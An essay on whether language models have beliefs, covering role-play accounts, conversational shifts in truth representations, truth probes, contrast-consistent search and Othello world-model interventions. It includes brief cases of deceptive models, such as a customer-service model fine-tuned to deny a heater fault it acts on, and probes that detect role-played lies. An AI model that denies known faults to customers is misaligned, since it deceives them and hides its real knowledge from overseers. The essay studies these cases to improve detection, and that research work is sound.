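All these methods start from a model's answers, but a credence can be read from those answers in more than one way. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80 per cent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by outputting, with probability 1, the answer followed by "I am 80% sure". Andrews and Sarkar used the numbers that models stated, while the assent formula uses the probabilities of the words. The two methods can give different credences, and it is unclear which, if either, measures how strongly a model believes something.

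The assent formula can't show that a model has beliefs. A toy fortune-teller that answers "yes" to seven questions in ten, whatever they are, would get a credence of 0.7 in everything. Hofweber and colleagues offer the formula for models that already have beliefs. They say it captures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that could lie.

Suppose a company fine-tunes its customer-service model to deny that a heater has a faulty valve. Asked about the fault, the model gives a probability of 0.02 to assenting and 0.38 to dissenting, so the formula gives it a credence of 0.05 in the fault. But when customers describe a leak, the model tells only those whose heaters have the fault to replace the valve. The formula would give the same low credence if nothing in the model represented the fault.

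## Belief, supposition and role-play in a language model

The customer-service model might represent the faulty valve while denying the fault. A model can also output that the earth is flat without believing it. So a state that matches the truth on ordinary questions may still not be a belief.

### One sentence in four settings

Suppose researchers have found a state that takes one value for "round" and another for "flat" when the text concerns the shape of the earth. They could give the model the sentence "The earth is flat" in four settings:

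- a plain question, in which a user asks whether the sentence is true;
- a novel whose narrator lives on a flat earth;
- a sincere speech by a flat-earther;
- an explicit supposition, such as "Suppose the earth is flat. How would sailors find their way?"

The state might be the model's own belief about the earth, a supposition, a representation of what the speaker believes, or a representation of what the text will say. If the model is well informed, each interpretation predicts a different pattern.

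| Setting | Model's own belief | Supposition | Speaker's belief | What the text will say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Round | None | Round, if the speaker is the usual assistant | Round |
| Novel | Round | Flat | Flat for the narrator, probably round for the author | Flat |
| Flat-earther's speech | Round | None | Flat | Flat |
| Explicit supposition | Round | Flat | Round, for most speakers | Flat |

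A plain question about the Earth's shape can't show whether the state is the model's own belief, because the assistant's view and the expected answer are both "round". The speech is a better test. To separate what a speaker believes from what she will say, researchers need an insincere speaker, such as a flat-earther who writes "round" in a geography exam to pass.

Suppose the state registers "flat" in one of these settings. This is a mistake if the state is the model's belief, because the earth isn't flat, but not if it is a supposition. Whatever the earth's shape, a representation of the speaker's belief is correct if she thinks the earth is flat and wrong if she is joking, and a representation of what the text will say is wrong if the next sentence is "At least, that's what I used to think".

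A state that represents what a speaker believes, or that predicts what a text will say next, might still be a belief, but about the speaker or the text. A model could have both kinds of state along with its own belief about the subject. A geographer listening to a speech arguing that the earth is flat believes that it is round, knows that the speaker disagrees and can often guess her next sentence. Finding a representation of the speaker's belief therefore doesn't show that the model has no belief of its own.

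### Role-play

When someone asks a chatbot a plain question, the answer comes from a character, the assistant. Developers often describe this character in instructions at the start of the conversation, and fine-tuning can make it the model's default. According to the role-play account, which Shanahan has developed with several colleagues, the network produces the assistant's words much as it would produce a flat-earther's. If so, the assistant's answer that the earth is round reports the network's own view no more directly than the flat-earther's speech does.

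The comparison with an actor is useful but imperfect, because an actor has opinions of her own and usually knows which part she is playing. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the underlying model as a simulator that generates a set of characters, or simulacra, "in superposition". Suppose a text begins "I have studied the shape of the earth for ten years". The writer could be a surveyor or a flat-earther, and the model may give some probability to continuations that suit each. Running the model twice from this opening may produce two different characters. So there may be no fact about what the character believes until the text settles it, whereas a person who hasn't revealed her opinion usually already has one.

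Another reason Shanahan gives for caution about simple chatbots is that they can only exchange text. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can look inside before answering, but a simple chatbot cannot. He thinks less caution is needed as developers add cameras, and then robots or avatars that the model can control. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might similarly narrow the gap between playing at having desires and really having them.

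Being able to check is a reasonable requirement for beliefs about a particular pot, but less obviously so for beliefs about the shape of the earth, which most people have never checked. A camera also doesn't settle which reading is right, because a robot could see that the pot is empty while playing a character who insists that it is full. A state that followed the character's claims would still not be the robot's belief about the pot.

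### The network, the character and the conversation

The same network may output that the earth is round as the assistant in one conversation and that it is flat as a character in another. If the network is the believer, either it has contradictory beliefs or at least one of the outputs doesn't express what it believes. If each conversation has its own believer, the two may disagree, as two people might.

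Chalmers takes the second view, though he speaks of quasi-beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) sets out the four candidates Chalmers considers.

- The model itself is a set of numbers, which do nothing until a computer runs them.
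- A hardware instance is a particular set of machines running the model. It handles many users' conversations at once, and one conversation can move between machines without the user noticing.
- A virtual instance is one running copy of the model, which different machines may implement at different times. But a company can switch to another model in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
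- A thread is a series of instances linked by the conversation. One instance succeeds another if it receives the earlier instance's conversation history, including the latest input and output, as its own context.

Chalmers prefers the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post about his argument, compares the thread to an online shopping cart. Different computers around the world may store and display the cart at different times, but it is still a real cart that a shopper can fill and empty.

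Congdon objects that some services send one message to a fast model and the next to a slower one, which he counts as two threads in one conversation. On the definition above they seem to be one thread, since the second model receives the first one's history. His more serious objection is that a user can tell the model to act as a villain, and its apparent beliefs reverse at once. The thread continues, so on Chalmers's view a single interlocutor seems to have changed its mind without any evidence. One could say instead that a new character has appeared, but then the character would be the believer, rather than the conversation.

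In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that characters really have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their opponent, Jonathan Birch, regards the lasting companion that users seem to meet as an illusion. Birch points out that a data centre in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation and another in Virginia the next, and that only the written record connects the two steps. He compares this to a doctor taking over a colleague's patient and reading the notes.

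Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of a model are more alike than two doctors. If the second doctor had exactly the first one's memories and dispositions, she would presumably be psychologically continuous with him. They accept that this reply fails when a service switches between different models. Their main argument against Birch is that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, because each predicts the other, and can therefore survive a change of model. On the interpretationist view they adopt, the character has mental states if attributing them predicts the conversation better than any simpler description does.

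By this standard, not every character has beliefs. In one of Keeling and Street's examples, Roberta and Callum play Dungeons & Dragons as a queen and a bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen and the bard predicts the game fairly well, but attributing them only to Roberta and Callum predicts it better and requires two minds instead of four. The standard therefore implies that the queen and the bard have no minds of their own. Keeling and Street argue that conversations with a language model are different, and they reject the suggestion that a model with a mind is merely playing a character without one.

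They may be right about present models, but the example shows how someone could prove them wrong. If researchers found that the network keeps its own view of the earth's shape while producing the flat-earther's speech, the network would look more like Roberta, and we would have less reason to attribute beliefs to the flat-earther. Evidence that the network has beliefs would therefore tend to weaken the case for attributing beliefs to its characters.

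If a character is the believer, the same state can also look accurate or mistaken depending on whether we assess the network or the character. Suppose a network playing a flat-earther has a state that correctly represents her as thinking the earth is flat. The state is accurate as the network's representation of her view. But if she is a real believer and the same state gives her that view, her belief is false. We don't have to choose between these assessments with a novel, because its narrator doesn't exist and so nobody has the false belief.

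### How a truth-related state changes during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues, including Shanahan, tested whether an internal state that separates true answers from false ones keeps doing so as a conversation develops. They mainly used the largest version of Google's Gemma 3, a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters.

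They wrote yes/no questions, half of them with the true answer "yes", and gave the model each question followed by each answer. They then trained a classifier on the activations at the word "yes" or "no" to tell true answers from false ones. If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one, their measure was

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

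where the sum is over all the questions. A positive margin means that true answers generally score higher, and a negative one means that false answers do.

In the first test, a user told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples followed. By the end of this exchange, the margin had become negative, even for basic science questions. This suggests that the classifier had found something closer to "the answer called for here" than to "the true answer". Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new classifier on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it had to pick out the true answers in both.

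The researchers used the new classifier with two conversations that ended in strange claims. In one, already published, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers gave it the text as if it had. The margin for general questions stayed positive, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

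| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after opposite day | Correct after consciousness conversation | Correct after chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

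The consciousness figures depend on which answers the researchers consider true. For example, they treat "no" as the true answer when someone asks the model whether it has subjective experiences. The chakras conversation mostly avoids this problem.

The results fit the speaker reading quite well. Someone playing opposite day hasn't changed her mind, so a state that represents her beliefs should stay the same while her answers reverse. A character who sincerely claims divine powers has different beliefs, so the state should change. But the researchers had trained the new classifier to classify opposite day correctly, and it may have learnt an exception for that game while otherwise tracking which answers will appear in the text.

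Another test gave the model a script in which two language models argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin moved back and forth as the model switched sides. It probably represented the current speaker's view rather than the model's own belief, since a believer would hardly change her mind with every speech.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed after the model had supposedly written a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the one under test. The speaker reading predicts this too, since an assistant who writes a story on request doesn't come to believe it. But the researchers asked their questions after the story had ended, so the test doesn't show what the state registers while the narrator is speaking.

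Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the changes as role-play rather than changes of belief. One reason is that Gemma changed in much the same way when it had written its own side of the consciousness conversation. The changes were also easy to partly undo. When the researchers added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved substantially back towards the true answers.

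Someone who thinks that the model has beliefs could reply that it was persuaded during the conversation and then corrected. That could explain the chakras conversation, but it is a strained explanation of the argument between two speakers. A better reply is that the classifier followed one direction in the activations, and the network might represent the facts more stably elsewhere. The experiment doesn't rule this out.

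Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and a 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer, also reversed on opposite day, but it got only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions right to begin with, so the longer tests had no reliable starting point. Because they read the activations after the answer had appeared, they couldn't tell whether the state they measured had helped to produce it.

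### Results that would separate the readings

Millière and Buckner describe Chalmers's proposal for "propositional interpretability", in which researchers would look inside models for generalised versions of attitudes such as belief and desire. To distinguish a model's own beliefs from supposition and role-play, researchers would have to vary the speaker, the purpose of the text and the task while keeping the facts the same.

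An agent could write a speech for a flat-earther and also plan her flight from Santiago to Sydney. That journey is much longer on a popular flat-earth map, which has the North Pole at the centre, than on a globe. If one of the model's internal states represents the earth as round throughout, and the agent uses that state to estimate the flight time even while writing the speech, the state is a good candidate for the model's own belief. The state should also change in response to evidence about the world, whoever the current speaker is. Whether it would be a failure for the state to be false would still depend on what training selected it for.

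If the state is a supposition, it should appear when a user writes "Suppose the earth is flat", guide the reasoning that follows and disappear when she withdraws the assumption. It shouldn't affect the flight plan. If the state represents the speaker's belief, it should register "flat" for the flat-earther even while she writes "round" in her geography exam. If it represents what the text will say, it should register "round" there.

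Stories about mistaken people provide another test. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a bag. A model that distinguishes her belief from the facts should have one state that tracks where Anna thinks the keys are and another that tracks where they are. But the second state might only represent what the narrator believes. To check this, researchers could have Anna narrate the story and mention clues she doesn't understand, such as a jingling sound from the bag. If a state still registers "bag" while everyone in the story says "drawer", it isn't just copying a speaker's belief.

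Similar tests could help to show whether the believer is the network, a character it plays or a single conversation. If it is the network, the same state should guide its behaviour across different characters and conversations. If it is a character, the belief should return when the character does, perhaps even in a new conversation that describes the character in the same way. If it is a single conversation, something a user mentions early on, such as a meeting moving to Thursday, should affect how the network plays both the assistant and a villain later in that conversation, but have no effect in any other.

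## What probes can show about belief

Tests like the one with Anna's keys assume that researchers can tell from a model's activations whether it represents a sentence as true. They usually use a probe trained on true and false sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about. Researchers could check the scan by asking her, but a model's answers are part of what is in doubt.

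### How a linear probe works

A model's activation h after the last token of a sentence is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A linear probe subtracts the average activation μ over its training sentences, multiplies each remaining number by a weight and adds up the results. It then turns the total into a probability that the sentence is true:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

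Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and after the subtraction they were 2 and −1. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. The probe's loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, if the sentence is labelled true, and about 1.70 if it is labelled false. Training adjusts the probe's weights w to lower the average loss and leaves the model unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction if true sentences lie further along it than false ones.

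In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes of this kind on 1,116 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on 478 others. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one gets 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards.

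Success on new sentences shows that a probe can read the information from the activations, but a flexible probe may compute much of the answer itself. Belinkov describes how Hewitt and Liang checked for this by also training probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. If a probe gets 90 per cent right on the real labels and 85 per cent on the random ones, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes usually do much worse on random labels than on real ones, which is one reason researchers prefer them. But Ravichander and colleagues found that a probe can read a property from a model even when the property was no use for the task the model had learned.

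### Two early methods

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an influential probe for truth in 2023, using about 6,000 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), their probe was a small, nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it had not just learned facts about one subject. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probe was right 71 per cent of the time, while the model itself was right 53 per cent of the time when given five examples and asked whether each statement was true. The model's activations therefore seemed to contain information that it did not fully use in its answers.

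Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without truth labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It subtracts the average activation for each kind of text, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes". The probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training lowers the sum of two losses:

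consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, but then the confidence loss would be 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 do better overall, with a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04. Both losses stay the same if the two probabilities are swapped, so they don't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy for whichever direction scored higher, so it could never fall below 50 per cent.

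Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but that of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the method's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The misleading examples may have changed the model's answers but not its beliefs, or the method may have found something else that usually goes with correct answers.

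Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the method can't measure how confident a model is. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement. A probe that output 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation would have a confidence loss of 0.16. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the loss almost to zero, so training pushes the probe towards certainty.

### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods using Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They first trained copies of Azaria and Mitchell's probe only on statements without negation. They then trained new probes on more data, including negated statements from a different topic and the unnegated versions of the test statements. The ranges below cover the three layers they examined.

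| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

On scientific facts, the first probes did worse than chance on negated statements. If they had ignored "not" altogether, they would have been right only about 18 per cent of the time, because they would have been wrong wherever they had been right on the original statements. They seem to have responded to negation a little, but not nearly enough. If someone agreed both that the earth orbits the sun and that it doesn't, we would doubt that her answers expressed a belief about the solar system.

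Contrast-consistent search did no better. Its probes achieved very low losses but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it. Subtracting the average activations had not removed this grammatical difference, and the probe had learned to detect negation instead of truth. Its answers were still consistent because only one sentence in each pair contained "not".

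Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. Take any yes/no property of questions, however silly, and let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now set

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. No probe can have a lower loss, yet this one detects only whether the question has the silly property. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

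In "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery", researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing positive or negative film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect which word was there, and their accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In another, the prompt explained that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave her wrong answer for those texts, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights.

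Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not Alice's opinion itself. But they doubt that more consistency conditions would solve the problem, because other people's beliefs are often consistent too. Representing what various political groups and religions believe would help a model predict text from the internet.

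### Truth and its companions

Labels rule out "Banana", but not properties that are closely correlated with truth. Researchers can only label a sentence if they know whether it is true, so they choose sentences they can check. As a result, nearly all the true sentences in their data are also widely believed, easy to verify online and consistent with textbooks. A probe that had found any of these properties could score almost as well as one that had found truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen such properties, including "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by most Westerners".

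Mistakes in the labels make it harder to tell whether a probe detects truth or common belief. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the claim that humans have five senses, labeled as true. This is a common belief but not clearly true, so a probe for common belief would score better on it than a probe for truth would.

Researchers can test whether a probe detects only how popular a claim is. They can collect popular misconceptions, such as the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and well-established facts that few people know. If the probe classifies the misconceptions as false and the obscure facts as true, it isn't detecting popularity alone. But this test doesn't separate truth from what experts accept, because researchers rely on experts for their labels. Any sentence the experts were wrong about would be mislabeled.

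*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares false statements that people of a particular era believed with statements that were false even by that era's standards. A probe that separates these two groups points in a direction almost at right angles to the truth probe, so the model seems to represent "people believed this then" separately from whatever the truth probe detects. This makes it less likely that the truth probe detects popular belief in general, though it could still detect what people believe now. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief.

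### Truth directions that generalise

Later probes did much better on negation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and tested three sizes of LLaMA-2. As well as ordinary linear probes, they used one that needs no gradual training. They averaged the activations for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference as the truth direction:

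w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Probes worked better when they were trained on statements together with their opposites, and when the models were larger. In the two larger models, probes trained only on sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and matching sentences with "smaller" correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false. Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so the probes had few shortcuts to rely on.

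Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes weren't just detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that answer makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was −0.89. A probe trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, so the truth probes must have used something else.

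Reversal under negation doesn't rule out popular belief, however, because popular belief reverses too. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France will normally reject the claim that it isn't. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why the earlier probes had failed. They found that two directions together account for most of the difference between true and false statements. If a is the activation for a statement and μ the average for its topic, then approximately

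a = μ + τg + τps

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g runs from false to true for both kinds of statement, while s runs from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones.

1. For ordinary statements, the difference between true and false activations is 2(g + s).
2. A probe trained only on these statements will therefore tend to point along g + s.
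3. For negated statements, the difference is 2(g − s).
4. On that difference, the probe's score changes by 2(g + s) · (g − s), which equals 2(|g|² − |s|²).

If s is as long as g, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If s is longer, the probe gets them backwards. Training the probe on both affirmative and negated statements lets it find g.

In LLaMA3-8B, a probe using g was right 94 per cent of the time on topics it had not met in training. Similar pairs of directions appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families. Bürger and colleagues also tested the probe on role-play. In one example, the model plays an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites and denies that there are any pests. The probe correctly sorted about 94 per cent of 104 clear lies and truthful replies. This is impressive for a probe trained on plain facts, but the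 house was fictional, and the agent's denial was false only according to the prompt. The direction therefore seems to register what is true in the situation described, which could be a supposition.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 qualify these results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that failure on negation depends more on the model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that the probes in that paper generalized well to simple logical variations but less well to general-knowledge quizzes. They also report that *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested altered versions of statements, found probes more fragile than earlier work had suggested. According to its subtitle, representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance".

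Poulis and colleagues' results depended heavily on the layer. Between the fourth and tenth layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on ordinary sentences about cities had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. In these layers, the direction that reverses with negation was much stronger than the general one, as the derivation above would predict. By the middle layers, the general direction was the stronger, and the same kind of probe handled negation well.

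Probes had more persistent trouble with harder sentences. One task used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained directly on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. The truth direction also changed when the model was asked whether a statement was correct instead of just being shown it. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original.

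These failures are evidence against a single truth direction that works everywhere, but not necessarily against the model having beliefs. A person who reads a claim about five cities may have no opinion until someone asks her to count. Similarly, the model may not have computed an answer for the probe to find. Poulis and colleagues studied only models with up to about 9 billion parameters and did not compare the probes with the models' answers, so their results can't show which of these failures were due to the probe.

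### False beliefs and truth labels

All these studies score a probe by how often it is right about the facts. This is the wrong test for a probe meant to read beliefs. If a model believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a good belief probe should report that belief. But when the labels record what is true, that report is counted as the probe's mistake.

Suppose a model has correct beliefs about 90 of 100 test statements and false beliefs about the other 10. Three probes might then score as follows.

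| Probe | Agrees with the facts | Agrees with the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every belief correctly | 90 | 100 |
| Gives the true answer every time | 100 | 90 |
| Misreads 10 true beliefs and gives the true answer wherever the model is wrong | 90 | 80 |

The best and worst belief probes have the same accuracy, and the probe that always gives the true answer appears to outperform both. Researchers who chose the most accurate probe would therefore choose one that missed every false belief.

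A probe could find the truth even in a model that is mistaken. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a man who forecasts share prices successfully by predicting the opposite of what his uncle, who is always wrong, tells him. His forecasts depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but they are not his uncle's opinions, and his uncle would never invest based on them. A probe might likewise learn that certain patterns accompany popular errors and reverse its answer whenever they appear.

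Researchers could instead label each sentence with the model's own answer. But the probe would then learn to predict the model's answers, and would indicate that the customer-service model believes the heater has no fault. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is currently no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or what they think the model knows.

Marks and Tegmark avoid part of the problem by using only statements that their models very probably get right. On such statements, truth labels and belief labels are nearly the same, so training doesn't penalise the probe for matching the model's false beliefs. But the data also contain hardly any false beliefs on which to test the probe. The natural next step is to train a probe on easy statements, fix its weights, and apply it to subjects on which the model is likely to be mistaken.

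### When a probe's mistakes would be evidence

Suppose many guidebooks say a museum closes on Mondays, when it actually closes on Tuesdays. A probe trained on easy facts classifies "The museum closes on Mondays" as true. The probe could be faulty, or it could have correctly read a false belief. The second explanation becomes much more plausible if the model also schedules a tourist's visit for Tuesday and advises a school party not to come on Monday.

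One case proves little, so researchers would need many. They might take 200 false statements and find that the probe classifies 40 as true. If the model acted on 30 of those 40 (75 per cent) but on only 16 of the other 160 (10 per cent), the probe's mistakes would be informative. If the two rates were about the same, the mistakes would probably be noise.

The comparison should also hold among statements that are equally common in the training text. Otherwise, a probe that detects only how common a statement is could pass, because models often repeat popular errors. The actions should require the model to use the information in new ways, not just repeat the sentence. Cases where the model's answers and actions differ, as with the heater, would be especially useful, because if a probe predicts only what the model will say when asked, asking the model is easier.

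Several studies have used parts of this design. According to Poulis and colleagues, a 2023 study by Kevin Liu and others documented three ways truth probes disagree with models' outputs, and found that the probes were often better calibrated when the outputs were uncertain. Better calibration makes a probe more useful for finding the truth, but the probe might be correcting the model's beliefs instead of reading them. Lampinen and colleagues come closer to the full design, since their probe began to favour false answers about chakras in the same conversation in which Gemma's own answers became false. But the behaviour they compared with the probe consisted only of answers, and role-play explains both changes.

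*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest in design. It trains versions of the model Qwen3-32B so that each should accept one of four made-up "worlds", or sets of claims, and reject the other three. Researchers therefore know in advance which claims each version should treat as true, whatever the facts are. The paper uses Bürger and colleagues' method to find a truth direction in the original model, then applies it unchanged to the trained versions. For each version, it compares the score for its own world with the average score for the other three.

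The study also repeats the comparison with negated claims. If a version represents its world as true, negation should lower the scores for that world and raise the scores for the others. A probe that detected only familiar phrases should not show this pattern, since "not" leaves most of the phrase intact. The design would still need a link to behaviour, because a model can learn the claims in the text about a world without relying on them for anything else.

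On 200 ordinary statements, the direction had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of the 15 models tested. This is a strong result for a probe that nobody had adjusted to the new models, but it is less reassuring for someone looking for rare false beliefs. When the threshold let 5 per cent of false statements pass as true, the probe typically recognised 76 per cent of the true ones. Suppose a model believed 20 out of 1,000 false statements, and the probe responded to those 20 as it does to truths. It would flag about 15 of them, along with about 49 that the model did not believe. Roughly three in four of the apparent false beliefs would then be probe errors, and researchers would need to use the model's behaviour to distinguish them from the real false beliefs.

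Even if a probe's mistakes predicted a model's behaviour well, the probe might not have found the state that produces that behaviour. A falling barometer similarly predicts a storm, but holding its needle still would not prevent the storm.

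## What interventions and circuit analysis can show about belief

To test whether a model uses a state that a probe can read, researchers change the state and leave the input alone. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with an Othello player who hears calls from outside that nearly always name legal moves, then finds two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the board. Finding the seeds is like using a probe, and intervening is like swapping one seed for the other sort and listening for a change in the next call.

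Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a good probe could mislead here. The network's activations might preserve only the list of moves so far, and a probe that had learned the rules during its own training could work out the board from those moves. In that case, changing what the probe reads would not make the network's moves fit a different board.

Damaging almost any part of a network will change its output somehow, so for an intervention to be a good test, researchers need to predict in advance which outputs should appear and which should disappear.

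### Reading and altering an Othello board

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

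In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

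The researchers first used probes to read the board from the network's activations. Nonlinear probes misread only 1.7 per cent of squares on the trained network, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained one. Linear probes misread at least 20 per cent even on the trained network. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced the linear probes' errors to their labels, which marked discs as black or white. The network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With labels to match, linear probes were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time.

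The next step was to alter the network's representation of the board. Suppose it is black's turn, and in a row of four squares the first holds a black disc, the next two hold white discs, and the last is empty. Black may play on the empty square because that traps the two white discs. If the network is then made to represent the black disc as white, it should stop predicting that move, unless the move also traps discs in another direction.

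Li and colleagues adjusted the activation x until the probe read the board they wanted. If B′ is that board and L is the probe's loss when B′ is the label, each adjustment was

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Training a probe changes its weights to fit the activation, whereas here the weights stayed fixed and the activation changed. The researchers made the change in a middle layer and again in every later one, because later layers also draw on information that the first change leaves untouched.

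Finally, they compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. Because the list is as long as the number of legal moves, every illegal move in it means a legal one is missing. Errors therefore come in pairs, so the predicted moves must have matched the legal moves exactly in at least 94 per cent of cases.

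Nanda and colleagues got similar results more simply, by adding a vector that pointed towards "mine" or "yours" at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc from the board and left an average of 0.02 errors. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

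### A false belief or a changed input

Nanda and colleagues describe the intervention as making the model "believe" in an altered board. The description is natural because a state represents a black disc as white, and the network then predicts a move that is illegal in the actual game. But perhaps the researchers only changed an input to the layers that predict moves. Someone who types a wrong number into a spreadsheet also changes every total that depends on it, and nobody would say that the spreadsheet now has a false belief.

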